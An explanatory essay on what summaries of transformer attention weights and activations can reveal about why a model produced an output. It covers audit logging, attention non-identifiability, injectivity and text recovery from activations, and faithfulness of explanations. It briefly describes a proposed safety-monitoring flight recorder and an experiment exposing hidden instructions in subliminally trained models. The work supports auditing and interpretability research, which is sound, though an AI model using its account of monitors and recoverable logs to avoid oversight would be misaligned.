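# Can summaries of attention and activations show why a transformer produced an output?

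## What a transformer computes, what a record keeps, and what "why" can mean

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models. It turns a text into long lists of numbers, passes these lists through several dozen layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A user sees the input and output text. The numbers in between are the model's internal state, which the computer normally overwrites soon after the response ends.

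A transformer turns its input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, so anyone who has to explain the output afterwards has reason to want them. There are too many to keep for every conversation, so proposals for auditing language models often rely on compressed records of attention weights, which determine how the model combines information from different places in the text, and activations, the vectors of numbers it computes along the way. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* proposes, as a research idea, a recorder that would log lightweight summaries during routine operation and switch to full capture when a monitor detects a possible safety violation. How much an investigator could learn from such a record about a particular output depends on what the model computes, what the record leaves out, and what exactly the investigator wants to know.

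Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant's file is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and contains an application form, bank statements, a credit report with two missed payments, a postcode and a letter from an employer. The prompt ends with a request for a one-word decision, and the model outputs "decline". Months later the applicant complains, and an investigator has to find out why the model produced that answer.

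### One forward pass

A tokenizer first splits the file into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each number; in a small current model, this vector has 4,096 entries. The vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it.

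Each layer has an attention part and a part called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Only attention moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores how well the query at the current position matches the key at each other position by taking their dot product. The full formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

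softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions. Another matrix maps the mixture back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. In models that write text from left to right, a mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions.

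In the loan file, a head at the final position might give a weight of 0.67 to the word "missed" in the credit report. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. The weight describes only the first, so it doesn't measure the importance of the missed payment. After ten or twenty layers, the residual vector at "missed" also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions, so the head may be taking the name of the lender from it.

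The MLP works on each position separately. "Attention Is All You Need" defines it as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix, adds a bias, sets negative results to zero, and then applies a second matrix and bias. Many newer models replace the zeroing with a smoother function. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

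After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "decline" receives 0.62 and "approve" 0.35. The serving software then picks a token. If it always takes the most probable one, the probabilities determine the choice. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would pick "approve" in about one run in three, so a complete answer to the investigator has to include the random draw. The software adds the chosen token to the input, and the model computes the next one.

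Because of the mask, the keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows. The server can therefore keep them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token. For the loan file, in a model with 32 layers where every head has its own keys and values, the cache takes about 5.2 GB. It is only a partial and temporary record of the run, because it contains no queries, attention weights or MLP neurons, and servers reuse the memory for other customers.

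### The size of a full record

A full record stores all attention weights and activations of a run without loss. For example, a model might have 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096, with each number stored in 2 bytes. (The layer count and width are those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026).) For a run of 10,000 positions, one residual vector per layer and position takes 32 × 10,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 GB. The MLP neurons would add about 10 GB.

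Attention weights, by contrast, belong to pairs of positions. The mask leaves 10,000 × 10,001 / 2 pairs, about 50 million. Each of the 1,024 heads has a weight for every pair, so together the weights take up about 100 GB. Averaging over all heads and layers reduces this to about 100 MB. The token numbers, at 4 bytes each, take up 40 KB.

The gap widens with length. A file of 100,000 tokens would need ten times as much space for its residual vectors, about 26 GB, and a hundred times as much for its attention weights, about 10 TB.

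The attention weights don't remain in memory to be saved, either. *FlashAttention* (2022) splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, loads them into the chip's small, fast memory, and keeps only the accumulated output and two running numbers for each position (the largest score so far and the sum of the exponentials). *FlashAttention-2* (2023) explains that the computation never writes the large intermediate matrices to the GPU's main memory, and that much of its speed comes from this. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes the method as the default across modern language-model software. An operator who wants the weights has to compute them separately, either during the run or later from a saved input.

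Researchers can store data on a very large scale. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes to produce one set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The full residual vectors and attention weights for roughly a million loan files would fill the same space. A busy commercial service can handle that many requests in a short time, so nearly all practical proposals use summaries.

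### What the usual summaries discard

A summary is made from the full record and discards some of its information. The sizes below are for the same loan file and model, and the choices of 10 weights, 50 directions and 100 features are illustrative.

| Record | Approximate size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights averaged over heads and layers | 100 MB | Which head and layer gave the weight |
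| 10 largest attention weights per head and position | 410 MB | All smaller weights |
| Mean and variance of each residual vector | 1.3 MB | The direction of the vector |
| Projection of each residual vector onto 50 directions | 32 MB | Everything outside those directions |
| 100 active features per residual vector | 190 MB | Whatever the feature dictionary fails to reconstruct |
| Residual vectors of the last layer only | 82 MB | The contributions of single layers |
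| Residual vectors at one position, all layers | 260 KB | All other positions |

Averaging attention weights across heads can make very different computations look the same. If one head in a layer gives the missed payments a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 heads give them 0.01 each, the average is about 0.038. A layer in which every head gives them 0.038 has the same average, although none of its heads concentrates on the missed payments. Averaging across layers also combines weights on different kinds of vectors, because a vector in layer 2 still resembles a single word, while one in layer 30 mixes information from several words.

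A top-k record, which keeps the k largest weights, suits heads that concentrate on a few tokens but does badly with diffuse ones. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 5,000 tokens of bank statements, each token gets 0.0002, and a record of the top ten loses 99.8% of the total. If the model had estimated the applicant's income from many small deposits, most of the evidence would have been in the discarded weights.

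*The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* lists the means and variances of activations among its lightweight options and uses them to detect anomalies. That use seems right, because shuffling the 4,096 entries of a vector leaves their mean and variance unchanged but gives the next layer a completely different input. These statistics may reveal that a run was unusual, but they don't preserve the content of the activations. A low-dimensional projection keeps more of it. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most over a sample of texts, and the recorder stores the coordinates along those directions. However, the projection can miss directions that vary little but strongly influence the output. A direction that separates one kind of loan applicant from another may hardly vary in a general sample, and the projection would then leave it out.

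Feature lists have become the most ambitious kind of summary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines it in two steps. The encoder, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), determines how strongly each direction is active, and the decoder, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The paper's single-layer dictionaries contain between 16,000 and about a million directions, and training targets 10 to 150 active directions at a time. Many directions have meanings people can name, so an investigator could read the list of active directions almost like a set of keywords.

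The list leaves out the difference between x and x̂. McDougall and colleagues measure this loss in two ways. They calculate the share of the variance that the reconstruction fails to explain, and they replace the original with the reconstruction in the running model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They note that the variance figure doesn't account for the error's effect on the output, and they list as an open problem how much sparse autoencoders miss and how much this matters in practice. Both measures are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the error on one loan file was harmless or contained the information that tipped the decision.

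Some researchers save every layer but only one position. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B, records 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers for each test case, taken at the last prompt token before the answer. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 670 KB. Such a record contains whatever information about the loan file had reached the final position, but not the positions it came from.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a compact log to let an auditor check whether a provider ran the model it advertises. The server records the logits at each decision point, which takes about 1 KB per token. A log for the loan file would take about 10 MB and could help establish that the right model wrote "decline", but it isn't designed to show why the model did so.

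### Four meanings of "why"

The investigator's question is ambiguous. She may want to know what text the model read, which is a problem of input recovery. Perhaps the software cut off the employer's letter because the file was too long, or a scanned attachment contained an instruction to reject the loan application. She can answer this question immediately if someone kept a log of the 10,000 token numbers. If nobody did, the answer depends on whether the surviving internal records determine the text, which is a mathematical problem.

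Or she may want to know which parts of the text changed the output. Input attribution involves a comparison between the actual run and a run in which something was different. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the score of token i as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

where ℓ is the logit of the output in question. If the logit of "decline" falls from 5.0 to 3.2 when the investigator removes the missed payments, their score is 1.8. A positive score need not mean that the decision would have been different, since "decline" may still be the most probable word. The score also depends on what takes the place of the missing text. Madsen and colleagues stress that a model may never have met an input with such a gap during training, in which case the change partly reflects its response to an odd document. Repetition causes trouble too: if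 the bank statements mention the same missed payments, deleting them from the credit report may change nothing.

State reading concerns what information or concept was present in the activations. An investigator who suspects discrimination might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, and find that it can predict the applicant's likely ethnic background from the residual stream at layer 20. The applicant's name and postcode would make this quite possible. The result would be disturbing, but it would not yet establish discrimination. Madsen and colleagues describe a gap between the presence of information and its use, and a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model's output does not depend on the property.

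Finally, mechanism is the internal computation that carried the effect from input to output. For the loan file, a mechanistic answer would name the heads that moved information about the missed payments to the final position, and the MLP layers that turned it into a higher logit for "decline". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes factual explanations from counterfactual ones. A picture of the attention weights gives a factual explanation of where the model attended. A claim about mechanism needs a counterfactual explanation, which ablation provides by removing or neutralising a component and measuring the effect.

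Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A probe may find the postcode's social meaning in the activations even though removing the postcode doesn't change the probability of "decline". An experiment may leave little doubt that the missed payments changed the output without showing which heads were involved. The investigator would not need to know that for many complaints. A bank that has to tell an applicant which facts counted against him wants input attribution, whereas an engineer who has to repair the model may well want the mechanism.

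Madsen and colleagues divide the field differently, asking what in the input mattered, which concepts were responsible, and which training data the output resembles. Their question about concepts combines state reading with a claim about causes, and they require each concept's contribution to appear in the sum that makes up the logit. An investigator may also reasonably ask about training data, but no record of a single run contains it. Their own method retrieves only similar examples, and they explicitly decline to claim that those examples influenced the output.

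### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the investigator receives an explanation in the form of a copy of the loan file with the two missed payments highlighted in dark red. It looks right because a human loan officer would have stopped at the same lines. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all, because legal consequences follow from it. The highlighted loan file could do similar damage if the postcode actually determined the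 model's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, a rule that many evaluations break. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

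Intervention can replace human judgement. If the red shading means that the missed payments mattered most, removing those lines should change the output more than removing other lines. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests of heat maps assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails in the loan file, where a debt of €20,000 matters little beside a high income but a great deal beside a low one, so neither figure has an importance of its own that a shade of red could represent.

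Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into a definition with two conditions. An explanation must predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. The first condition is hard to dispute. The second is strict, and few ordinary models meet it when arbitrary passages are deleted. It also favours the kind of model that Madsen and colleagues build at Guide Labs, which is trained on masked text and so has learned to respond to missing tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Still, the concern behind the training condition is sound, and it applies to any experiment that deletes lines from a loan file.

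Neither paper requires explanations to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, which by definition loses information, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to assess faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even for a single input. An investigator handling one complaint needs an explanation that is faithful on that input, and a good average over thousands of other cases gives only indirect support.

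### Lost information and unreadable information

If every explanation loses information, a summary is not flawed merely because it does too. But a recorder's designer chooses what to discard before anyone knows what the complaint will be about. If the record keeps only attention weights averaged across heads, even a skilled investigator cannot later use it to work out what one head attended to.

A full record removes that obstacle, but it is still hard to interpret. The main difficulty, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises it, is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions in the same space, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues add that the entries of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, since rotating the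 whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They also calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the residual stream has to carry the results of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. An investigator with all 100 GB of the loan file's internal state would still have to work out what the numbers represent.

Storing more data can overcome only one of the two obstacles. If a probe finds a property in the complete residual vectors but not in the 50-dimensional projection, compression caused the failure, and storing more would have helped. Storing more can't show whether the model used a property that the probe already finds in the complete vectors.

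Compression may be the easier obstacle to remove. Given the same weights and tokens, the forward pass is in principle a fixed calculation, so the 100 GB could be recomputed from the 40 KB of token numbers, to the extent that replay works on real hardware. The weights also matter because a full record describes only one run, while input attribution and mechanism both involve a comparison with a run that never took place, such as the one in which the credit report was clean. An investigator who has the model can carry out that run, but with only the stored numbers they can at best estimate its result.

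## Mathematical results on what can be recovered from internal records

An investigator who has only part of a run's internal state may be able to work out the rest, if the stored numbers determine the missing ones. According to the two best-known mathematical results, an attention head's output usually does not determine the attention weights that produced it, but a complete set of activations almost always determines the text that the model read.

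### From a head's output to its attention weights

A hidden quantity is identifiable if the observations fix it uniquely. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether this holds for attention weights when the observer knows a head's output and the vectors that went into it. They write the output as the matrix product

AT

Row i of A contains the attention weights at position i. Row j of T is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its weight on token j. Each row of the output is therefore a weighted average of the rows of T.

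The rows of T come from value vectors with only d_v entries, a number known as the head dimension. Mapping these vectors back to the full width of the residual stream cannot create new independent directions. For a text of d_s tokens, this gives

rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v)

When the text has more tokens (d_s) than the head has dimensions (d_v), some rows of T are linear combinations of others. Some nonzero lists of d_s numbers, ã, therefore satisfy ãT = 0. Adding any such ã to a row of attention weights doesn't change the head's output or anything later layers compute from it. The solutions ã form a space of at least d_s − d_v dimensions.

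To be valid, the adjusted weights must add up to 1, and none can be negative. The first condition requires the entries of ã to add up to zero, which removes at most one dimension from the space of possible adjustments. The second holds for any small enough adjustment, because a softmax gives every token a positive weight. So there are infinitely many valid alternatives whenever the number of tokens exceeds the head dimension by more than one.

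The smallest example has three tokens and a head dimension of one. Suppose the tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2. With weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the output is 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1. With weights of (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), the output is also 0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1. Any weights of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) give the same result. The loan model, with 32 heads and a width of 4,096, has a head dimension of 128. At the last of the 10,000 positions, a head's attention weights can therefore vary in at least 9,871 independent directions without changing its output.

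When a head concentrates on one token, the range of alternative weights may be narrower. If the weights in the small example are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), every valid alternative gives the first token between 0.97 and 0.985. But if the middle token has the 0.98, its weight could be anything from 0 to 1, because its contribution lies halfway between those of the other two. A sharp attention pattern therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights are unique, an exception that Brunner and colleagues also note in general terms.

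Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. A head calculates its weights from queries and keys, so it cannot produce every valid set of weights. If each key has d_k entries, the matrix of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most d_k. An alternative set of weights counts only if a score matrix within that limit can produce it, which rules out many alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not always unique.

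The three-token example still holds despite the objection. If the tokens' keys are the single numbers 1, 0 and 1, a query of 1.50 produces the weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), and a query of −2.08 produces (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). Bhardwaj and colleagues propose changes to the architecture that would restore uniqueness, such as shorter keys or much longer value vectors, and report that these did not harm performance on ten text classification datasets. These changes may help people who design new models, but they don't help with a complaint about an existing one.

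### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues try to remove any part of the attention weights that has no influence on the head's output. They split each row of A into a component that T maps to zero and a component at right angles to it, which they call effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the correct output of 1. These numbers add up to 0.6, so they are no longer shares of a whole, and in other cases some of them are negative.

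Brunner and colleagues then compared raw and effective attention in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions and has a head dimension of 64. For Wikipedia passages of fewer than 64 tokens, the two were identical. Beyond that length, the correlation between them fell as the passages grew. The theory predicts this, because the space of irrelevant adjustments grows with passage length. Some conspicuous patterns disappeared in effective attention, including the large weight that heads in BERT's middle layers give to the marker that separates sentences. Earlier research had found this pattern and suspected that the attention to the marker does nothing. The longest passages had 128 tokens, so a file of 10,000 tokens is far outside the range they tested.

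Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted corrected attention weights that an investigator could still read as a distribution. Their "efficient" attention removes only adjustments that leave the sum of the weights unchanged, so the corrected weights always add up to 1. However, some can be negative, as the last row of this table shows, so the paper's proof that they cannot be is wrong. All three rows use contributions of 0, 1 and 2.

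| Attention weights | Head output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.15 | (0, 0.03, 0.06) | (0.76, 0.33, −0.09) |

Naim and Asher tested the method on four text classification datasets, using small networks with a single attention layer instead of full transformers. Replacing the raw weights with the efficient ones barely changed the predictions, but substituting clearly different efficient weights did change them. They see this as an answer to critics such as Jain and Wallace, whose experiments found that very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. Their argument establishes that some changes to attention must change the head's output. However, in the first two rows of the table, the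 efficient version spreads attention evenly over the three tokens, which neither run did.

### When the weights themselves were recorded

Because different weights can produce the same output, a head's weights can't always be inferred from its output, but an investigator with a log of the weights doesn't need to infer them. If the log contains (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the head used those weights, even though an alternative exists. But she can't claim that the output was 1 because the middle token received so little attention, since eight times as much would have led to the same output.

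The recorded weights contain information that effective attention leaves out. Suppose the third token's contribution falls from 2 to 0 while the weights stay the same. With weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the output drops from 1 to 0.10, but with (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) it drops only to 0.80. Effective attention is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict this difference. Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that affects the output. That is correct for the vectors in that run, but input attribution concerns what would have happened with different vectors. In a real model, changing a token would usually also change its key, and therefore the weights, so a prediction from the recorded weights would only be approximate.

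Calculating effective or efficient attention requires T, which a log of attention weights alone doesn't include. The investigator would also have to store the value vectors or recompute them from the text.

### What averaging over heads destroys

Non-identifiability means that different attention weights can produce the same output. Averaging the weights over heads causes the reverse problem, because runs with the same averages can produce different outputs.

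The output of an attention layer is the sum of AT over all its heads. Consider a layer with two heads and a loan file in which two words matter, "missed" and "repaid". The first head adds 1 to the logit of "decline" if it attends fully to "missed" and subtracts 1 if it attends fully to "repaid". The second head never affects this logit. It may be tracking grammar, for instance. If the two heads swap the words they attend to, this happens:

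| | First head (missed, repaid) | Second head (missed, repaid) | Average | Change in the logit of "decline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.8 |
| Run 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.8 |

The average is the same in both runs, although the layer pushed the model towards "decline" in the first and away from it in the second. Storing the average with more decimal places wouldn't help. A separate record for each head would distinguish the runs, but the investigator would still have to know that only the first head writes to this logit, and that information is in the model's parameters, not in any attention record.

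### Why different prompts lead to different activations

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reaches the opposite result. It proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token position. A function that never maps two inputs to the same output is called injective.

This is surprising because single components of a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for example, gives practically the same result for a vector and its double. But this happens only when two vectors satisfy an exact relation, and the number of possible prompts is finite because the vocabulary is fixed and prompt length is limited. The proof shows that if a model's parameters are chosen at random, the probability that any two prompts produce vectors with such a relation is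 zero.

Take two prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token vector that a model with parameters θ computes for s. The squared distance between the two vectors is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. All the operations in the model are real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series describes them exactly. This is true of multiplication, exponentials, division and the smooth activation functions of current models, and it carries over to any combination of them, including h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a coastline has no area.

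One setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to exclude the first possibility. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off the layers works, because the last vector is then the embedding of the last token. If they differ only earlier, a head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first difference and copy it to the end. The parameter settings that make the two prompts collide therefore have zero volume. Developers draw a model's initial parameters from a continuous distribution, so the probability of drawing one of these settings is zero. The number of prompt pairs is finite, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

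Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps by gradient descent. Each step is locally reversible, except on another set of parameters with zero volume. A step can therefore stretch or bend a region of possible parameters, but it can't flatten the region into a set with zero volume.

"Almost surely" refers to the random choice of initial parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result for any particular model that a bank has bought. Developers could deliberately create a collision by giving two words the same embedding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result from the final layer to every layer, but points out that the proof doesn't cover training that clips gradients or updates parameters at low precision, both of which are common.

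The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which real computers don't have. A residual vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Above roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share the same last-token vector. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, though, and two real loan files may never share a vector.

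### Searching for collisions

Because the theorem doesn't establish whether existing models have collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues looked for them directly. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They treated a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

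In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every word in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. These comparisons still cover a negligible fraction of all possible texts. They also provide little evidence about the case an auditor would worry about most, two long files that differ in one digit near the beginning. Von Strauss measured how far the last-token vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts, focusing on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. This distance shrank as the prompts became longer.

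### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm called SIPIT for finding the text, since knowing that only one text fits a vector doesn't identify it. SIPIT needs the model's parameters and one layer's activations at every token position. It relies on the activations at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

Suppose the vocabulary is "paid", "missed" and "twice", and the unknown prompt is "missed twice". The algorithm starts with the stored vector for position 1. It runs the model on each word, and only "missed" reproduces the vector. For position 2, it tries "missed paid", "missed missed" and "missed twice", and only the last one matches. This takes at most six trials, three for each position. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the maximum is T × V trials, whereas guessing the whole text at once could take V to the power of T.

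Even so, trying every word would be slow with a real vocabulary, so SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to test first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with parameters compressed to 4 bits, prompts of only 10 tokens took about nine minutes, and SIPIT tested around 270 candidates per token. At that pace, the loan file would take more than six days, even if later tokens took no longer than early ones.

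In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. For each position, their method gradually adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the stored vector, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with standard settings, and 97.5% with more steps and more candidates. SIPIT was much faster and recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the methods. The stored vectors therefore contained enough information, and the other method's failures must come from its search.

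Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered much more reliably, which helps investigators but also means that stored activations don't protect privacy. One wrong token spoils the rest of the text because the method builds on earlier tokens, but the mistake is easy to detect. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model again, the total mismatch with the stored vectors was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. An investigator could therefore check a recovered text without seeing the original.

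### Rounding and missing positions

A recorder will probably store activations at reduced precision to save space. SIPIT tolerates errors as long as each stored vector moves by less than half the smallest distance between candidates. Von Strauss turns the same idea into a rule for rounding. If a recorder rounds each of d entries to the nearest multiple of δ, an entry moves by at most δ/2 and the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors at a distance of m therefore remain distinct if

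δ < m / √d

For the smallest distances found in Llama-3.1-8B, rounding steps below about 0.000016 in the first layer and 0.0097 in the last satisfy the rule. Coarser rounding may also work, since the rule is sufficient but not necessary.

The results depend on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the model's parameters to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. This resembles a bank running a lower-precision version of the model, which still computes detailed activations. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, as a recording system would. At 8 bits he also found no collisions among his sampled prompts, but at 4 bits he found a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

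A record may also lack most of the token positions. Some studies save only the activations at the last prompt token. In theory even that vector identifies the text, but SIPIT can't use it because it has no stored activations to compare with its candidates for the first token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. The investigator could still test a specific suspicion. If she has the loan file both with and without the employer's letter, she can run each version and see which one reproduces the stored vector.

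The gap between theory and practice is wider later in the computation, at the model's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to the probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs. The experiments used models that had hidden instructions to love a certain animal and then wrote only sequences of numbers. With unlimited data, the original instructions would fit the sequences better than any others. In practice, the search found instructions that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but the wording differed from the original. A search like this could be enough to expose a hidden instruction in the loan system, but it would not establish the exact text.

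### Why the theorems do not cover summaries in general

The injectivity theorem is about complete activation vectors. A summary applies another function to these vectors, and this function may give the same result for different vectors.

The method of proof would extend to some very crude summaries, such as the mean of a residual vector's 4,096 entries, because that mean is also a real-analytic function of the parameters. With unlimited precision, this one number would almost surely be different for every prompt. Stored in 16 bits, it can take at most 65,536 values, so among 65,537 different loan files at least two must have the same mean. A theorem about exact real numbers therefore gives little assurance about a small record. Other summaries don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For example, a list of active features drops everything below a threshold, so changes below that threshold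 can leave the list unchanged.

Larger summaries may be enough to identify the input text. Attention weights averaged over all heads and layers still take up far more space than the token numbers, and they may well differ between any two real files. An investigator who had several candidate texts could run each one and look for the matching averages. This is compatible with the example of the two heads, because the averages would help her find the text and the recomputed run would show which head attended to "missed". Whether a given kind of summary would identify the text depends on its precision and on the candidates, and cannot be determined from either theorem.

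Brunner and colleagues' theorem shows that a head's output may not determine its attention weights. This doesn't apply to weights copied directly from the run, such as a list of each head's ten largest, so the theorem doesn't settle the value of summaries either.

### Knowing the text without knowing the mechanism

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity provides a sound foundation for probing and causal analysis. It does mean that if a probe fails to find a property of the input in the complete vectors, the information is still there. But the theorem also applies to an untrained model with random parameters. It applies both to a model that ignores the applicant's postcode and to one that rejects people because of it, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

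With the recovered text and the model, the investigator can recompute every attention pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such patterns reveal the model's method, using a task with a well-known algorithm. The model reads a string of brackets of several types and has to predict which bracket can come next. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A programmer would keep a stack of the open brackets and look at the top one, so one might expect an attention head to concentrate on the last bracket that is still open.

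Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can continue bracket strings correctly with a much weaker property. They assumed that its first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. The second layer must then make the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel. Inserting matched pairs into a string does not change the correct continuation, but if every pair left a small remainder, enough of them would outweigh the open bracket that determines the answer. Under some technical conditions and with a suitable MLP, cancellation is also sufficient.

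A model can do this with completely uniform attention. In "( [ ]", the vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, and the average contains only the vector for "(", divided by the length of the string. Normalisation restores its size, and the MLP turns it into a prediction of ")". Wen and colleagues trained models of this kind, which reached more than 99% accuracy. Their attention weights would be identical for all strings of the same length, so even a complete record of them would contain no information about the brackets.

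Ordinary training didn't produce the expected pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained small models from 40 random starting points. The models were at least 97% accurate, but the average squared difference between their attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Fixing the first layer in a simple form lowered the average to 0.24, so tighter constraints can make the patterns more alike.

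They proved a similar result for the model's parameters. For any chosen weight matrix in a large random transformer, one can set selected parameters to zero in two ways to get two models that share that matrix but behave differently, so no one could tell them apart by inspecting that matrix alone.

These experiments used tiny models and an artificial language, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that readable attention patterns never occur. They also exempt research that traces how several components work together, although in causal experiments of that kind more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. Their result most weakens the case for a log that contains only attention patterns. In the uniform bracket model, an investigator would have to look for the algorithm in the value vectors and the MLP.

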